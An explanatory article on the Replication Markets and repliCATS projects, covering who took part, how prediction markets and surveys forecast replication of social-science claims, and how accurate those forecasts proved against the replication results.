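According to *Forecasting Newsletter*, unipedal began with a statistical model of which studies would replicate, but found it more profitable to predict price movements, and later automated the trades. The formula shows why this could be profitable. If a trader buys 117 shares in the sleep claim for 58.5 points and others then push the price from 0.60 to 0.80, selling the shares brings in 85 points. The trader keeps the profit of 26 points whether or not the claim would replicate, and can invest it elsewhere in the same round. A bet on replication had only about a 1-in-30 chance of a payout, so the quickest way to gain points was to anticipate other traders.

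## Who took part and how accurate the forecasts were

Replication Markets needed a large crowd because 300 new claims arrived every month. The team advertised through mailing lists, Twitter and blogs, and anyone could join. In *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, Dreber (2019) asked scholars to bring their students and "any other interested parties", hoping to create "a wise and diverse crowd". In a post on the forum LessWrong, *help forecast study replication in this social science*, the team offered over $100,000 in prizes to a target pool of 500 forecasters. Earlier markets had been about 75% accurate, and the team thought it could beat 80%.

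### Recruitment and turnout

By the start of the opening survey, 478 people had signed up, and 226 of them completed it. About 217 people traded in the market that followed. According to Gordon and colleagues, 64% of the traders had also completed the survey, which implies that roughly 300 people took part in the survey, the market or both.

Anyone could take part, but 80% of the people who completed the survey worked or studied at universities, and 11% came from the private sector. Only 7.5% were senior academics. About a third had worked on a replication study, and 37% had used a prediction market before. More than half (56%) listed psychology as an interest and 44% listed economics, but only 10–11% listed each of political science, education, and sociology and criminology. About 39% of the papers that SCORE sampled came from those last three groups, so the crowd had few specialists for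 many of the papers.

Turnout in the regular rounds is harder to trace. Liu and colleagues report 508 eligible participants, 218 active traders and 1,729 trades for the first round of markets. These figures evidently come from the opening market on general replication rates, because the trades Gordon and colleagues list for its 12 questions also total 1,729. Later, more than 1,500 people were eligible but only about 150 were active.

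That was a small group for 300 claims. A claim's market forecast got full weight once the claim had 25 trades. For every claim to reach that number, 150 traders would have had to make 50 trades each in two weeks, whereas the average trader had made eight in the opening market.

Liu and colleagues say that participation and engagement rose after the team began awarding monthly survey prizes. They cite winners who mentioned the prizes in tweets and on personal websites. These mentions show that some winners were pleased, but people who won nothing and stopped taking part would not have posted them. The team was also sending monthly reminders and running a leaderboard, either of which could have raised participation. A fairer test would have offered prizes on a random half of the batches and compared how many people completed the batches with and without prizes.

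### One very successful forecaster

The trader known as unipedal, who blogs under the pseudonym Alvaro de Menard, finished first in three of the ten survey rounds and six of the ten market rounds. In *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It*, de Menard claims no expertise in any of the fields and describes skimming 2,578 papers in a year at about two and a half minutes each, or about 107 hours in total and 11 hours a round.

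De Menard argues that this was enough because weak papers have "obvious, surface-level problems". Typical warning signs were a tiny sample, a p-value just under 0.05, or a main finding that depended on an interaction, where one factor changes the effect of another. De Menard rated interaction findings about 10 percentage points less likely to replicate. Many of the claims with forecasts above 85% were ones that hardly anyone would doubt, such as that homeless students have lower test scores.

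De Menard's first places do not show that the forecasts were accurate. The blog post appeared in September 2020, more than a year before the market payout, so the market rankings cannot have depended on replication results. They probably valued each trader's shares at current prices, which would have favoured traders who predicted price movements well. The survey rankings used surrogate scores, which depended on other people's answers.

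Such concentrated success also raises doubts about how many people's opinions the prices reflected. Averaging many opinions improves a forecast when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. If a few people trade on most of the claims and others leave the resulting prices alone, fewer mistakes cancel out. De Menard's average forecast was in line with the average market price of 54%. De Menard may have reached a similar judgement independently, followed the market, or moved its prices by trading.

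The repliCATS team used group discussion instead, following the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For each claim, people gave the lowest and highest probabilities they found plausible and a best estimate, then revised all three after discussion. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, for example, five groups of five people used the protocol to judge 25 claims. In some months, repliCATS awarded prizes to the people who had assessed the most claims, which gave participants no reason to guess what others would say but didn't directly reward careful judgement.

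### Results on 37 claims

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared both teams' forecasts with the results of 37 high-power replications. The counts in the last row follow from the percentages.

| Measure: median (range) | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
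| Share of claims correct | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |
| Number correct out of 37 | 27 (25–28) | 25 (22–29) |

The AUC measures how well the forecasts ranked the claims, and random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5. The ranges evidently cover the different ways each team combined its forecasts. They are not margins of error, which would be much wider.

The Center for Open Science's press release *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the best results as 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. The ranges in the paper show that these two figures are swapped.

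Replication Markets did better than chance, with 27 correct answers out of 37, or 73% (95% confidence interval about 57% to 85%). If roughly half of the claims replicated, the interval for the AUC is about 0.60 to 0.92. The median result fell short of the 80% the team had hoped for, but the sample is too small to rule out a true accuracy above that.

The sample is also too small to show which team was better, since their median results differ by only two claims. With so few claims, it is hard to tell whether forecasters improved on the simple p-value rule, which Twardy, in *Replication*, put at 60–70% accurate. If the rule had been right on 24 of the 37 claims and the forecasters on 27, and the two had disagreed on nine, the forecasters would have been right on six of those nine. Someone guessing at random on nine claims would get at least six right about a quarter of the time.

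The tested claims also may not have been typical of all 3,000. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers but 35% of those with completed replications, while the shares of education and political science fell. The forecasts' accuracy may have differed for studies that were too expensive or difficult to repeat.

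In April 2021, before any results were available, Twardy guessed that Replication Markets had "probably" done worse than the earlier markets' 73%. Its median score was also 73%. Twardy thought 80–90% should be possible, partly because traders in the earlier markets had received no feedback to learn from, but SCORE's traders received none either.

SCORE's three automated systems did worse than the human forecasters. According to the Center for Open Science, none of them consistently predicted which claims would replicate. These systems therefore did not meet DARPA's goal of rating claims in seconds.

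All of these scores depend on what counts as a successful replication. When Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different yes-or-no measures, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The significance criterion that forecasters used gave 49.3%, and its results almost perfectly matched the judgements of the researchers who worked on the replications. The median effect in the replications was a correlation of 0.10, less than half the original 0.25.

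### Did forecasters beat the p-value?

The COVID-19 round allows a direct comparison of surveys, markets and the p-value rule. For *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) obtained replications of 35 of the 100 claims and kept the 29 with enough statistical power. Of these, 19 replicated. In the table, average accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so higher is better.

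| Method | Average forecast | Claims correct | Average accuracy | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening price, from the p-value | 60% | 22 of 29 (76%) | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Final market price | 62% | 20 of 29 (69%) | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Average survey answer | 65% | 21 of 29 (72%) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Five forecasters with the best surrogate scores | 66% | 22 of 29 (76%) | 0.65 | 0.41 |

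The market's opening prices correctly forecast the results for 22 claims, counting any price above 50% as a prediction that the claim would replicate. Its closing prices were correct for 20. After four weeks of trading, the forecasts were slightly less accurate on every measure. A difference of two claims could easily be chance, but there is no sign that traders added any information beyond the p-value. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have given 19 correct forecasts.

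It is unclear whether surrogate scoring made the forecasts better or worse. Choosing the five highest-scoring forecasters raised the number of claims forecast correctly from 21 to 22 and the average accuracy from 0.61 to 0.65, but the correlation with outcomes fell from 0.49 to 0.41.

COVID-19 preprints were unusually hard to forecast because most had not been peer reviewed and people's behaviour was changing quickly. A finding about social distancing in April 2020 might have been correct at the time and still have failed to replicate a year later. Forecasters had to judge both the quality of the study and how long its result would last.

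The repliCATS team asked 98 people with research experience, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, to judge the same claims as 88 undergraduates at a US university. Before discussion, the experienced groups were right 69% of the time and the undergraduate groups 59%. After discussion, the figures were 64% and 66%. Discussion seems to have helped the undergraduates but not the experienced participants. Scores on a quiz about statistics and replication did not predict accuracy.

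This supports the decision to let anyone take part in Replication Markets. Marcoci and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that also supports it, in which laypeople and first-year psychology students judged 27 studies. They were right 59% of the time when they saw only a description, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Much of the information forecasters need may therefore be in the statistical summary, which the p-value rule also uses.

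Across all 100 COVID-19 claims, market prices correlated much more strongly with experienced participants' forecasts (0.68) than with beginners' (0.35), but the experienced participants' forecasts were not clearly more accurate. As in the regular rounds, agreement between two sets of forecasts did not prove that either was accurate.

Other forecasting projects have had mixed results. A project published in 2026 covered 28 well-known experiments in social psychology and decision-making. Its market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, close to the 0.41 in the COVID-19 round, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 0.69. Forecasters were also too optimistic. The market predicted that 70% of the experiments would replicate, and 57% did. In another project, which tested established theories in new settings, surveys and markets were both right on only half of 22 tests. Forecasting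 whether a theory extends to a new setting may be harder than forecasting the result of a close repeat of the original study.

### Forecasts for whole fields and periods

In the opening round, participants forecast replication rates before they saw any of the claims. The table compares their average survey answers with the rates Tyner and colleagues found. The two papers' categories match closely but have slightly different labels.

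| Field | Forecast | Observed | Papers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58% | 42.5% | 24 |
| Political science | 49% | 52.0% | 15 |
| Sociology and criminology | 45% | 51.1% | 18 |
| Marketing, management and business | 43% | 47.2% | 36 |
| Psychology | 42% | 49.0% | 58 |
| Education | 42% | 63.1% | 13 |
| All of SCORE | 49% | 49.3% | 164 |

The overall forecast was almost exactly right if each paper counts once, but about six points too low if each claim counts once, which gives a replication rate of 55.1%. Making this forecast did not require much insight, since 49% of the findings in the four earlier projects had replicated.

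The forecasts look much less accurate for individual fields. Participants expected economics to do best and education to tie for last place, but education came first and economics last. So few papers were tested in each field that these results could be due to chance. Rough 95% intervals run from 25% to 62% for economics and from 37% to 83% for education, and each includes the forecast for that field. Tyner and colleagues found no significant difference between fields (p = 0.76).

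Economics was also the only field in which people with a declared interest were significantly more optimistic than everyone else. Gordon and colleagues could not say whether this reflected better knowledge or loyalty to the field. The low observed replication rate does not support the idea that these participants knew better, but 24 papers are too few to be sure.

Before Round 6, the rules changed so that data replications, which use existing data, also counted. Replications with new data succeeded for 47.8% of papers and data replications for 51.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forecasters had hardly distinguished between the two types in their answers, and because the success rates were so similar, they had little reason to on average.

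Participants had also expected newer papers to be more reliable, with replication rates rising from 43% for 2009–2010 to 55% for 2017–2018. They largely abandoned this view after seeing the papers. De Menard reports that the average forecast for individual claims rose only from 53.4% for 2009 papers to 55.8% for 2018 papers, and that forecasts for education ended up almost level with those for economics. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change by year of publication (p = 0.14). On both points, participants' forecasts after reading the papers were closer to the results than their first impressions.
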